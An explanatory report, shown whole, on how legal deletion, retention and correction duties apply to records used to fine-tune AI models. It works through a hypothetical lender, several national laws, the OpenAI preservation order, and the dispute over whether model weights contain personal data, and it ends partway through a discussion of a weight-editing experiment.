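# Deletion and correction duties for records used to fine-tune AI models

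## What happens to a record when a model is fine-tuned on it

Deletion and correction duties legally require an organisation to destroy a record after a set time, or to correct it if it is wrong. Banks, hospitals, employers and public bodies all have these duties in some form. They are easiest to picture with a database, where someone can find a record and remove or edit it. Many organisations now also use their records to train AI models, often by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that another company has already trained and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of records. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine its outputs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and deleting the record afterwards does not change them back.

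### Retention schedules, and a lender with 120,000 files

A record's retention period is how long an organisation may or must keep it before destroying it. Specific laws set some retention periods. Organisations must work out others themselves under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its storage limitation rule bars anyone from keeping data that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO notes that the UK version sets no time limits for particular kinds of data, so an organisation must choose a period and be able to justify it. In one ICO example, a bank can hold a customer's address, date of birth and mother's maiden name while the account is open, and may need some of this information for a further set time after the account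 closes. Credit reference agencies keep consumer credit data for six years.

Organisations write these periods into a retention schedule, which lists the types of record they hold, what each is for and how long they will keep it. Under the ICO's *Retention* guidance, the schedule should also give the reason for each period and what happens when it ends, such as deletion, archiving or anonymisation. The ICO suggests software that tags every record with its date and prompts someone when the date arrives.

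The duty to delete or correct a record falls on the controller, which Article 4(7) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) defines as whoever, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data". An organisation that trains a model can be a controller. *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), treats a company that builds a model for a customer as potentially only a processor, handling the data on the customer's behalf, while the customer is responsible once it sets the purpose and means. The CNIL also classes a company as a controller if it fine-tunes an existing model for its own purpose on a dataset it put together.

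In January 2026, a hypothetical lender holds the files of 120,000 closed accounts, 20,000 from each year from 2020 to 2025. It must destroy each file six years after the account closed. It fine-tunes a customer-service model on the files so that the model answers customers' emails the way its best staff do. It keeps names, dates and payment histories in the training data because the replies refer to them. The 2020 files fall due for destruction during 2026, the 2021 files during 2027, and so on, at 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day if closures were spread evenly. By the end of 2031, the lender must have destroyed all 120,000.

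One of the files, for a customer whose account closed in 2023, records a default (a failure to repay as agreed) that never happened. The lender may keep that file until 2029, but the customer can ask for a correction now. Under the CNIL's approach, the lender is the controller for both the files and the fine-tuning, even if it rents the computers from a cloud company.

### What deletion means in a database

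When a 2020 file reaches its deletion date, the lender's software removes it from the live system that staff work in, but last month's backup still contains it. The lender makes these copies of the system at intervals so that it can recover from a crash or a ransomware attack. The ICO accepts that data may remain in a backup until the next cycle overwrites it, provided the organisation puts it "beyond use", which means that it does nothing else with the data in the meantime. The ICO regards moving a live file to offline storage as continued processing rather than deletion, and that processing needs its own justification.

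Many controllers already struggle with erasure, the deletion of personal data either on request or because the ground for keeping it has ended. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, reports on a 2025 investigation by 32 European authorities in which 764 controllers answered questions about how they handle erasure. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Some controllers deleted data from a backup only when another backup overwrote it, and some doubted that they could change part of a backup at all. One controller could not work out which retention period applied to which activity, so it applied the longest to everything. Where editing a backup is unwise, the EDPB wants organisations to keep a record of erasure requests and repeat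 the erasures on any system they restore, since restoring a backup otherwise brings back the deleted files.

In the EDPB's *Danish SA* (2022), Denmark's supervisory authority (SA) announced that it had reported Danske Bank to the police and proposed a fine of DKK 10 million, about €1.3 million. For more than 400 of its live systems, the bank could not document whether it had rules for storing and deleting personal data, or whether anyone had deleted data by hand. Those systems processed the data of millions of people.

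So ordinary deletion is slower and less complete than it sounds. Still, the delay with a backup is acceptable because the next backup cycle overwrites the copy and nobody uses it in the meantime. A fine-tuned model has no such cycle, and the lender uses it every time a customer writes in.

### From file to weights

Fine-tuning starts with a text file of examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the instructions for its cloud service, asks for one example per line, each pairing an input with the output the customer wants. For the lender, the input might be a customer's email and account details, and the output might be the reply an employee sent. The minimum is ten examples, but Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands. If each of the lender's files yields one example, the training file has 120,000 lines.

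The training software runs an input through the model and compares the model's output with the staff reply. The size of the mismatch is a number called the loss. The software then calculates, for each weight it may change, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It works on a batch of examples at a time. Microsoft offers an automatic setting that makes the batch 0.2% of the training set, up to a maximum of 256 examples, which for the lender comes to 240 files. In its simplest form, one step is

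$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{240}\sum_{i=1}^{240}\nabla \ell(x_i,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights before the step, $x_i$ is one file in the batch, and $\ell$ is the loss on that file. The symbol $\nabla$ gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. The small number $\eta$ sets the step size. One full pass through the training set, called an epoch, takes the lender 500 steps, so after three epochs each file has been used in three of 1,500 updates.

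A single file contributes little to any training step, and its contribution is added to those of 239 others. The next step starts from weights that this file has already changed, so the file also affects the updates that other files cause. Nothing in the finished weights corresponds to one customer as a database row does. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of correction and erasure in machine learning, describes personal data in a model as implicitly encoded in its parameters, or weights. It adds that procedures that are trivial for a database become complex and resource-intensive for a model.

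How much of a record someone could later recover from the weights varies and has to be determined by experiment. OpenAI warns customers that a model may improve at first and then start to memorise the dataset instead of generalising from it, a failure called overfitting.

Using a finished model does not change its weights. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or outputs. If a clerk pastes an account file into a question, the weights are the same afterwards. Deleting a file that the lender did train on doesn't change the weights either, even if someone remembers to remove it from the training file as well as the database.

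### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning retrains every weight in the model, so each customised version of OpenAI's GPT-3 would be another 175 billion weights to store and run. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small separate set, called an adapter, alongside them. On GPT-3, this cut the number of weights to train by a factor of 10,000. Microsoft's fine-tuning service uses this method.

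The weights in a model sit in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, the method adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $k$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, where $r$ is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. An input $x$ then produces

$$y = W_0x + BAx$$

If $k$ and $d$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, $W_0$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536. Training usually begins with $B$ set to zero (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so the adapter contributes nothing at the start, and whatever it contributes at the end comes from fine-tuning.

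This property is useful to a controller that has to delete records. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review of the field, lists the ability to swap adapters without changing the base model as one of the method's advantages. If the lender deletes its adapter, it has the original model back, without any influence from the account files. But the adapter mixes what it learned from all 120,000 files, just as fully retrained weights would. Deleting it to remove the influence of the 20,000 files from 2020 also removes what the model learned from the 100,000 that the lender may still keep. The separation also may not last, because developers can merge the adapter into the base, replacing $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, to avoid extra computation when the model is in use. The files then influence the model's main weights.

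### The other copies

Fine-tuning also leaves ordinary copies of the records behind. The training file holds a second copy of the 120,000 accounts outside the account database, so a deletion job that runs on the database will miss it. OpenAI's sample record of an uploaded training file has no expiry date. Microsoft's cheaper "global" training option copies data and weights to whichever region does the training. There may also be a validation file of examples that the developer holds back to test the model.

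Fine-tuning also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Microsoft and OpenAI both save one after each epoch and keep the last three. Each is a working model that the customer can put into service. A Microsoft customer can also copy a checkpoint to another region, where it remains after the original is deleted. The copy does not appear in Microsoft's portal or in the service's list of checkpoints, so a lender that checked there would not find it. Deleting the training files, the model and the deployment (the running version that answers queries) takes separate actions. Microsoft removes a deployment that has been idle for 15 days, but the model remains.

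Everyday use of a model also creates logs. Depending on the features a customer turns on, Microsoft's service keeps message histories and "stored completions", which are pairs of inputs and outputs that the customer can use to fine-tune the next model. It may also hold some exchanges for human review of suspected abuse. An expired account file could get into a later training set through a stored conversation about it.

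The lender might also have put its files into a retrieval index, a searchable store from which software fetches relevant passages to add to the model's prompt. The files remain readable text in the index, and the lender can delete them much as it would from any database.

Later models are harder to trace because both companies let customers fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. If the lender builds its 2027 model on the 2026 one, the new model may inherit some of what the old one retained from the 2020 files, even though the new training file contains none of them. Grasshoff and colleagues use "models in the dark" for derived models that others build further down the chain without enough transparency to trace them.

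A lender could also lose the ability to retrain a model on the service that hosts it while still using the model every day. OpenAI, for example, is winding down its fine-tuning service. It has closed the service to new users and will let existing users start training jobs only for the coming months, but fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

The training files, logs and index entries are stored text, so with enough care the lender can find and delete them. For the weights, the first question is whether the legal duty to destroy a 2020 file, or to correct the false default, applies to the numbers that training on those files has changed. If it does, the next question is whether the lender can comply, both for 20,000 files every year and for one wrong entry in a file that it may otherwise keep.

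## Laws that say when records must be kept, deleted or corrected

The lender in the example chose its own six-year period, as the GDPR's storage limitation rule allows. Other laws set the number of years or require deletion after a specific event, such as a customer withdrawing consent. Most of their drafters had files and databases in mind, but California's AB 1008 explicitly mentions AI systems. None of the deletion rules below mentions model weights.

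### Fixed periods

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Section 15(a) (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/15*) requires a private company to permanently destroy this data once it has served its initial purpose or "within 3 years of the individual's last interaction with the private entity", whichever comes first. A fingerprint that an employer scans to clock a worker in and out has arguably served its purpose once the worker leaves.

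The company must also publish a retention schedule. In *Mora v. J&M Plating*, an Illinois appeals court held that a company needs a schedule as soon as it possesses the data, rejecting the trial court's view that BIPA set no time limit for creating one (discussed by the law firm Thompson Coburn in *Illinois appeals court holds that BIPA Section 15(a) requires retention and destruction*, 2022). A company that trains a model on voice recordings covered by BIPA should therefore already have a written schedule for destroying them.

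India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, notified in November 2025, require the largest platforms to erase a user's data after three years of inactivity. This applies to online shops and social media companies with at least 20 million registered users in India, and to gaming companies with at least 5 million. Under the rules' *Third Schedule*, the three years run "from the date on which the Data Principal last approached" the company, where the Data Principal is the person the data is about. If the rules came into force after that date, the period starts when they did, so no file reaches the limit before November 2028. Storyboard18's *DPDP final rules out* (2025) lists exceptions for account access and virtual tokens. The company must warn users at least 48 hours before it erases their data, and logging in restarts the three-year period.

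The US Fair Credit Reporting Act also limits how long credit bureaus may report negative information, but not how long they may store it. Bureaus generally may not include a debt sent to collection in a consumer report once it is more than seven years old, or a bankruptcy after ten. They may keep the entry in their own files. The Act lets them report older items when someone applies for a loan of $150,000 or more, which they could not do if they had deleted those items. If a bureau had trained a model on an eight-year-old default, the seven-year limit would restrict what the model could contribute to a report but would not require the bureau to remove anything from the weights.

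### Deletion when the purpose ends

The GDPR's storage limitation rule, Article 5(1)(e), allows personal data to be kept for "no longer than is necessary for the purposes" of the processing, without setting a fixed period. Article 17, the *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, lets individuals have their data erased once it is "no longer necessary" for the purpose for which the controller collected or used it. The controller must then erase it without undue delay (Article 17(1)(a)).

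The lender might try to avoid this by treating model training as a separate purpose, with a longer retention period than the account files have. That purpose would need a legal ground and would have to be compatible with the one for which the lender collected the data. The lender would still have to justify how long it kept the files for training.

In October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to the German website KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position would expressly allow organisations to rely on a "legitimate interest", without consent, when they use personal data to develop and run AI. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the law has not changed in the meantime. A firmer legal basis for training would not by itself determine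 when the lender must stop keeping the data.

The US rule on children's data sets a similarly open-ended standard. It implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, amended it in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, the operator of a website or app may keep information collected online from a child "for only as long as is reasonably necessary" for the specific purpose for which it was collected, and must then delete it.

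The 2025 amendment added that such information "may not be retained indefinitely". It also requires operators to publish a written policy that gives the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it, so they can no longer say only that they keep a child's data "as long as necessary". Bedoya (2025), then an FTC commissioner, singled out this change and wrote that the agency had repeatedly sued companies over their handling of children's data. The same set of amendments now requires a parent's consent for some uses of children's data in AI training, according to the title of the law blog Data Protection Report's *FTC’s COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

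### Requests, withdrawn consent and other events

Under the GDPR, a person can also ask for erasure after withdrawing consent, if the controller has no other legal ground for the processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* also lists a successful objection to the processing and unlawful processing as grounds. India's Act requires erasure when the person withdraws consent or once the company can reasonably assume that the data no longer serves its purpose, whichever is earlier, as the industry body DSCI explains in its *FAQ on Data Retention and Data Erasure*.

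Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a company that trained a model on a customer's messages with consent can still defend the training. But if the model still holds personal data from those messages, the company needs a legal ground for continuing to store and use that data after the withdrawal.

Closing an account may require deletion or only start a retention period. For the lender, closure starts the six-year retention period. When a ChatGPT user deletes an account, OpenAI schedules the data for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it.

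Illinois law on criminal records shows how much the wording matters, because it distinguishes expungement from sealing. To expunge a record, officials destroy it or return it to the person, and remove the person's name from public indexes. To seal a record, they keep it but make it unavailable without a court order. A sealing order goes to the public bodies that hold the record, and an employer that has already copied the record into a training file may never hear of the order. Even if the employer does, sealing by itself only limits access, which makes it closer to the credit-reporting rule than to a duty to destroy.

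### Why expiry differs from a request

The lender must erase its 2020 files even if none of the 20,000 customers asks it to. In a 2024 case involving the Budapest district of Újpest, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that Article 17(1) covers both erasure at a person's request and, independently, erasure that the controller must carry out on its own initiative. The court held that a data protection authority can order erasure even if nobody has requested it.

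A request concerns one person and arrives without warning. The controller normally has one month to tell that person what it has done, or up to three months if the request is complex or the controller has received many. People who ask for erasure can complain if they hear nothing. Nobody is waiting for an answer about the 2020 files, so if the controller misses the deadline for those, an audit or inspection is more likely to reveal it, if anything does.

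One customer's request also affects only one of the lender's 120,000 training files, while each year's expiry affects 20,000, a sixth of the original set. Even if a single file had a negligible effect on the model, the lender could not assume the same about a sixth of its data, particularly if accounts closed in the same year had something in common, such as a product the lender no longer sells.

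Expiry, however, gives the lender time to prepare. In January 2026, it knows that 40,000 of the files will expire by the end of 2027. If it expects to use the model for two years, it can leave those files out of the training set, or decide in advance when to replace the model. It can't do the same for requests because it doesn't know who will make them. Expiry dates are not always this firm. A user of an Indian platform can postpone the date by logging in, and under BIPA records may expire well before the three years are up if the purpose for collecting them ends sooner.

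### What must go, and whether difficulty is an excuse

Deleting the main record is rarely enough. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so it covers copies and information the controller has inferred, such as a credit score. BIPA covers information "based on" a biometric identifier and used to identify someone, however a company converts or stores it. That would include a face template, the string of numbers that software calculates from a photograph to recognise a person. India's Act extends the deletion duty to copies a company has given to its processors. COPPA's retention rule concerns information collected online "from a child", so an operator has more room to argue that the rule doesn't cover its own inferences.

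The GDPR's duty to erase has no general exception for technical difficulty. Article 17(3) exempts processing that is necessary for purposes such as exercising freedom of expression, meeting a legal obligation under EU or national law, or handling legal claims. It also exempts research and archiving where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, but this depends on the harm to the work, not on how hard the data is to remove.

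The drafters allowed for cost and difficulty in neighbouring provisions. When a controller must erase data it has made public, what it must do to inform other controllers under Article 17(2) depends partly on "available technology and the cost of implementation". Under Article 19, a controller need not notify recipients of the data if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The duty to erase has no similar wording, and the omission looks deliberate. A controller could still appeal to proportionality, a general principle of EU law, but it would be arguing for an exception that Article 17 does not contain.

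Section 35 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets a controller restrict the use of data instead of erasing it, but only where the processing is non-automated, as with paper files. The way the data is stored must also make erasure impossible or disproportionately difficult, and the person must have little interest in erasure. The exception does not cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is automated.

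China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) does have a general provision on difficulty. Article 47, in the English translation by Stanford's DigiChina project (DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*), requires an organisation to delete personal information "proactively" in five situations:

- it has achieved its purpose, cannot achieve it, or no longer needs the information for it
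- it has stopped providing the product or service, or the retention period has expired
- the person has withdrawn consent
- it handled the information in breach of a law or an agreement
- another law or regulation requires deletion

This law requires the organisation to delete the record on expiry. If the organisation fails to do so, the person can request deletion.

The article's last paragraph covers information whose legal retention period has not ended and information whose deletion is "technically hard to realize". In both cases, the organisation must "cease personal information handling except for storage and taking necessary security protective measures". "Hard" is a lower threshold than impossible, but the article does not define it or mention cost. It also leaves open whether a company can rely on a difficulty it created by training on the data.

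But the excuse does little for a company that wants to keep using its model. Article 4 of the PIPL defines handling to include both storage and use. Suppose a court decided that a fine-tuned model held expired customer information that was technically hard to remove. The company could store the model securely, but to answer customers with it, the company would have to show that doing so did not use the expired information. It might argue that a reply to one customer does not use another's data, or that software blocks the old data from appearing in replies. Either argument would be open to challenge, because Article 47 has no rule for a system that mixes many people's information and cannot use one person's separately. If the weights held no personal information, the company would not need the excuse for the model.

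This resembles the ICO's "beyond use" approach to backups. According to China Law Library's *Compliant Personal Information Retention and Deletion*, Chinese companies used to have little reason to worry about enforcement, but regulators began cracking down on breaches of the right to deletion in 2025, and new rules require auditors to inspect deletion policies closely. Serious breaches of the PIPL can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue.

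The European Commission's November 2025 draft changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation, would cover sensitive data, such as health information, that a developer finds left over in a training set or model. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Unlike the Chinese rule, this would let the developer continue to run the model.

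The table compares the main laws.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must delete | Is technical difficulty an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | The purpose ends, or three years pass after the last interaction | Biometric identifiers and identifying information based on them | No. A warrant or subpoena can suspend the schedule |
| India's 2023 Act and 2025 rules | Withdrawn consent or the end of the purpose; on large platforms, three years without contact | Personal data, including processors' copies | No, though another law may require longer retention |
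| GDPR | The end of the purpose, withdrawn consent, a successful objection or unlawful processing, among others | Personal data, including copies and derived data about an identifiable person | No general exception to the duty to erase |
| COPPA rule | The information is no longer reasonably necessary | Personal information collected online from a child | No |
| China's PIPL | The end of the purpose, service or retention period; withdrawn consent; unlawful handling | Personal information | Yes, but only storage and security measures may continue |
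| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Seven years for most negative items | Nothing; the bureau must leave the item out of most reports | The time limit requires no deletion |

### Correction

Under Article 16 of the GDPR, the lender's customer with the false default can have it corrected "without undue delay" and can have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. Article 5(1)(d) also requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. While the lender checks a disputed entry, the customer can ask it under Article 18 to restrict its use of that entry.

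Whether data is accurate depends partly on what it is for. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's wrong answers were not inaccurate data, because the purpose of keeping the script was to record what the candidate knew. The lender kept payment histories in the training data because the replies refer to them, so it would struggle to argue similarly that it used the files only to teach the model how its staff write and that a false default does no harm there. It could hardly maintain that accuracy was irrelevant if the model told the customer or an employee that the customer had defaulted.

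Article 46 of the PIPL requires an organisation to verify a person's information on request and correct or complete it "in a timely manner". Unlike Article 47, it has no exception for technical difficulty. US law lets a credit bureau store an accurate record of an old default indefinitely, but when an item is disputed, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must then correct or delete the item if it is wrong or cannot be verified.

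When a record has to be kept, correcting it also means replacing the wrong information with the right information. The lender may need to keep the customer's file until 2029, with the true payment history in place of the default.

### Laws that require records to be kept

The lender can't delete records early to be safe, because the EU's anti-money-laundering directive requires financial institutions to keep customer-identity and transaction records for five years after the customer relationship ends. They must then delete the personal data unless national law provides otherwise. On this reading, the directive would account for five of the lender's six years, and the lender would need a separate justification for the sixth. US workplace safety rules set a much longer minimum, generally requiring employers to keep employees' medical records for the length of their employment plus 30 years.

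A duty to keep a record does not give permission to train a model on it. The money-laundering directive forbids institutions from making commercial use of data they process under it. A file that a lender keeps only to comply with the directive should therefore not be in a customer-service training set, even while the law requires the lender to hold it.

Privacy laws also set minimum retention periods for some records. The PIPL requires organisations to keep certain impact assessments and handling records for at least three years. India's rules require consent managers to keep consent records for at least seven years, according to EY India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025). Consent managers are registered services through which people give and withdraw consent. A consent record can outlast the data it covers, and may itself identify the person who consented.

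The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not the lender's customer-service model. The documentation must describe the training data, where it came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it, but the developer need not keep the customer files themselves for ten years. The Act also requires companies to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. KIberblick reports that postponed deadlines for the Act have been in force since July 2026.

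Developers may also want to keep old training files so that they can later retrain a model without some of them. They would have to justify this under the storage limitation rule, like any other reason for keeping data.

### The OpenAI preservation order

In the US, an organisation that faces or reasonably expects a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant records, a step known as a litigation hold. If it loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, a court can impose sanctions under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

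The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on December 27, 2023. It wanted to search the logs of ChatGPT conversations for cases where the model had reproduced its articles. OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, including ones that users had asked it to delete. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the newspapers' request for "wholesale preservation" of the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the data of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world.

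On May 13, 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on until further notice. It applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang refused three days later in a second *Order* (2025), reasoning that the deleted conversations might differ from the rest. For example, a user who had found a way round the Times's paywall could have heard about the lawsuit and deleted the evidence.

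The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use through OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose agreements already meant that OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but under the order it kept them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. At a hearing on May 27, Wang told the parties that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

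OpenAI then took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected it on June 26. Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The two sides agreed to end the duty to preserve new data, and the court approved the agreement on October 9 in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The duty ended as of September 26, 136 days after the original order. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains the newspapers had identified, wherever the users were.

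For those 136 days, a US court order required OpenAI to keep chats that European users had a right to have erased. The GDPR's exemption for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so the US order did not qualify. OpenAI could have tried the exemption for data that is necessary for legal claims, but it would have had to show that every deleted European chat was necessary. The company said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. The October agreement removed most of the conflict by releasing European data from the order, except for accounts on the newspapers' list.

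The Times and other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleged in a motion for sanctions filed on July 9, 2026, that OpenAI had kept deleting conversations while the order was in force. They said that because of these deletions, OpenAI had replaced more than a million conversations, or 5%, in an agreed sample of 20 million. OpenAI has denied an earlier accusation that it destroyed evidence.

The order concerned stored conversations, but a hold could extend to a training file or a model. In February 2024, in one of its first requests for evidence, the Times asked for documents showing the extent to which its articles were stored or otherwise present in OpenAI's training datasets and models. If customers sued the lender over its model, the lender might have to keep the 2020 training examples, and perhaps the model too, past their deletion date. It would then need to store them separately for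 the case, as OpenAI did with the chats, and keep them out of the training set for its next model.

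## Whether the law treats weights as holding personal data

Once the lender has destroyed its 2020 files, it may also have to do something about the model, depending on whether the weights contain personal data. If they do, merely storing the model counts as processing that data, and the duties to erase and correct apply to the weights as they did to the files. If they don't, the lender only has to consider what the model writes about people. Data protection authorities disagree on whether weights contain personal data, and courts have split over a similar question in copyright law.

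### The argument that weights hold nobody's data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's state authorities, starts from how a language model handles text. Software first splits the text into tokens, numbered fragments usually shorter than a word. The paper's example is "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which a typical tokeniser splits into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller" and so on. The model has no entry for Mia Müller. Training only adjusts the relationships between fragments, so that after "Mü" the model gives "ller" a higher probability than "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort").

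The commissioner contrasts this with information that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, but a fragment like "ller" does not. In the commissioner's view, the probabilities that connect it to other fragments don't either, because they reflect patterns in the language as a whole. If so, whether the weights hold personal data doesn't depend on how skilled someone is at getting information out of the model.

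Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023, in guidance for public bodies. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is made from personal data but contains only aggregate results.

On this view, a customer could not demand that the lender erase or correct anything in the weights. The training must still be lawful, and people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The customer with the false default could therefore insist that the lender stop the model from repeating it.

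The argument from fragments proves too much. A text file is also a string of small units, none of which relates to anyone, and nobody doubts that a file about Mia Müller is personal data. What matters is whether the arrangement of the units gives back information about a person. A language model's probability of producing a particular passage, given a prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it:

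$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the model will produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. Common patterns in German explain why "ller" tends to follow "Mü", but not how a model could supply the right date and amount of one customer's default, with near certainty, when the prompt contains neither.

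The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but a model can hold personal data without retaining the whole set. If the lender's model retained the records of one customer in a thousand, it would hold data about 120 people.

The paper acknowledges that attackers have sometimes made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but its fallback argument is that this doesn't necessarily show storage in the legal sense. An output might match a real record by coincidence. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a means of identification also doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. An attack takes expertise and time, checking the result requires the original training data, and getting past a developer's safeguards might break German criminal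 law. The commissioner discounted research that put the cost of one attack at $200, because that figure covered the queries but not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

These points have some force for a general model trained on much of the web. They have much less for the lender, which has the files and can test its own model without needing unauthorised access. An outsider may struggle to prove that a statement came from the training data, but that is a separate question from whether they can identify the person it describes.

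The paper was controversial from the start, as Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that August. It also doesn't represent the position of Germany as a whole. The federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models and said the models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### The EDPB's test

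In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the EDPB rejected that general rule and told authorities to assess each model separately.

The EDPB treats some models as holding personal data because they are designed to provide data about the people in the training set. Its examples are a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that person, and any model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. The lender's model comes close to this category, but it receives the customer's account details in the prompt, so the lender doesn't intend it to recall them from training. The lender could no longer argue this if employees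 could type in a name and ask for the payment history.

For other models, the EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Such a model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

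Authorities must consider all the means of identifying people that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model. They must look at how unique and precise the training records are, how the developer trained the model and who can access it. They must also consider what other information could help identify someone, how much time and money it would take to obtain, and both current technology and likely developments. The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than a public one. Information that comes out of a model doesn't have to be accurate to be personal data, so a false statement that someone defaulted on a debt counts as much as a true one.

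The burden of proof falls on the controller. An authority should ask what the developer did to limit personal data in the training set, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy (which limits how much any one record can change the model), and which attacks it tested, how often and with what results. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that kind of attack. If the authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can conclude that the controller has breached its duty under Article 5(2) of the GDPR to demonstrate compliance, without first having to extract a customer's record from the model.

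"Insignificant" for every person is a demanding standard, and the EDPB gives no number for it. A low average extraction rate across the lender's 120,000 customers would not be enough if the model reproduced the unusual histories of a few of them. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts, so a judge could set a different threshold. The EDPB addresses the consequences of unlawful training, including possible orders to erase a model, separately.

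### Does the encoding matter?

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply to the Hamburg and Danish authorities. They argue that the format is irrelevant, because a JPEG or an MP3 is personal data if it identifies someone, even though nobody can read it without software. They also reject the Danish comparison of a model to a statistical report, because nobody can type a person's name into a report and get an answer about them. They answer the objection that models are probabilistic and often wrong by pointing out that a blurred photograph can still identify the person in it.

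Their remaining argument rests on an experiment with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They then used MEMIT, a method that alters selected weights, to change the answer to "Macron". The model's answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, but a differently worded question about the president still produced "Trump". They take this as evidence that the model stores personal data and that this data can be edited, though only partly.

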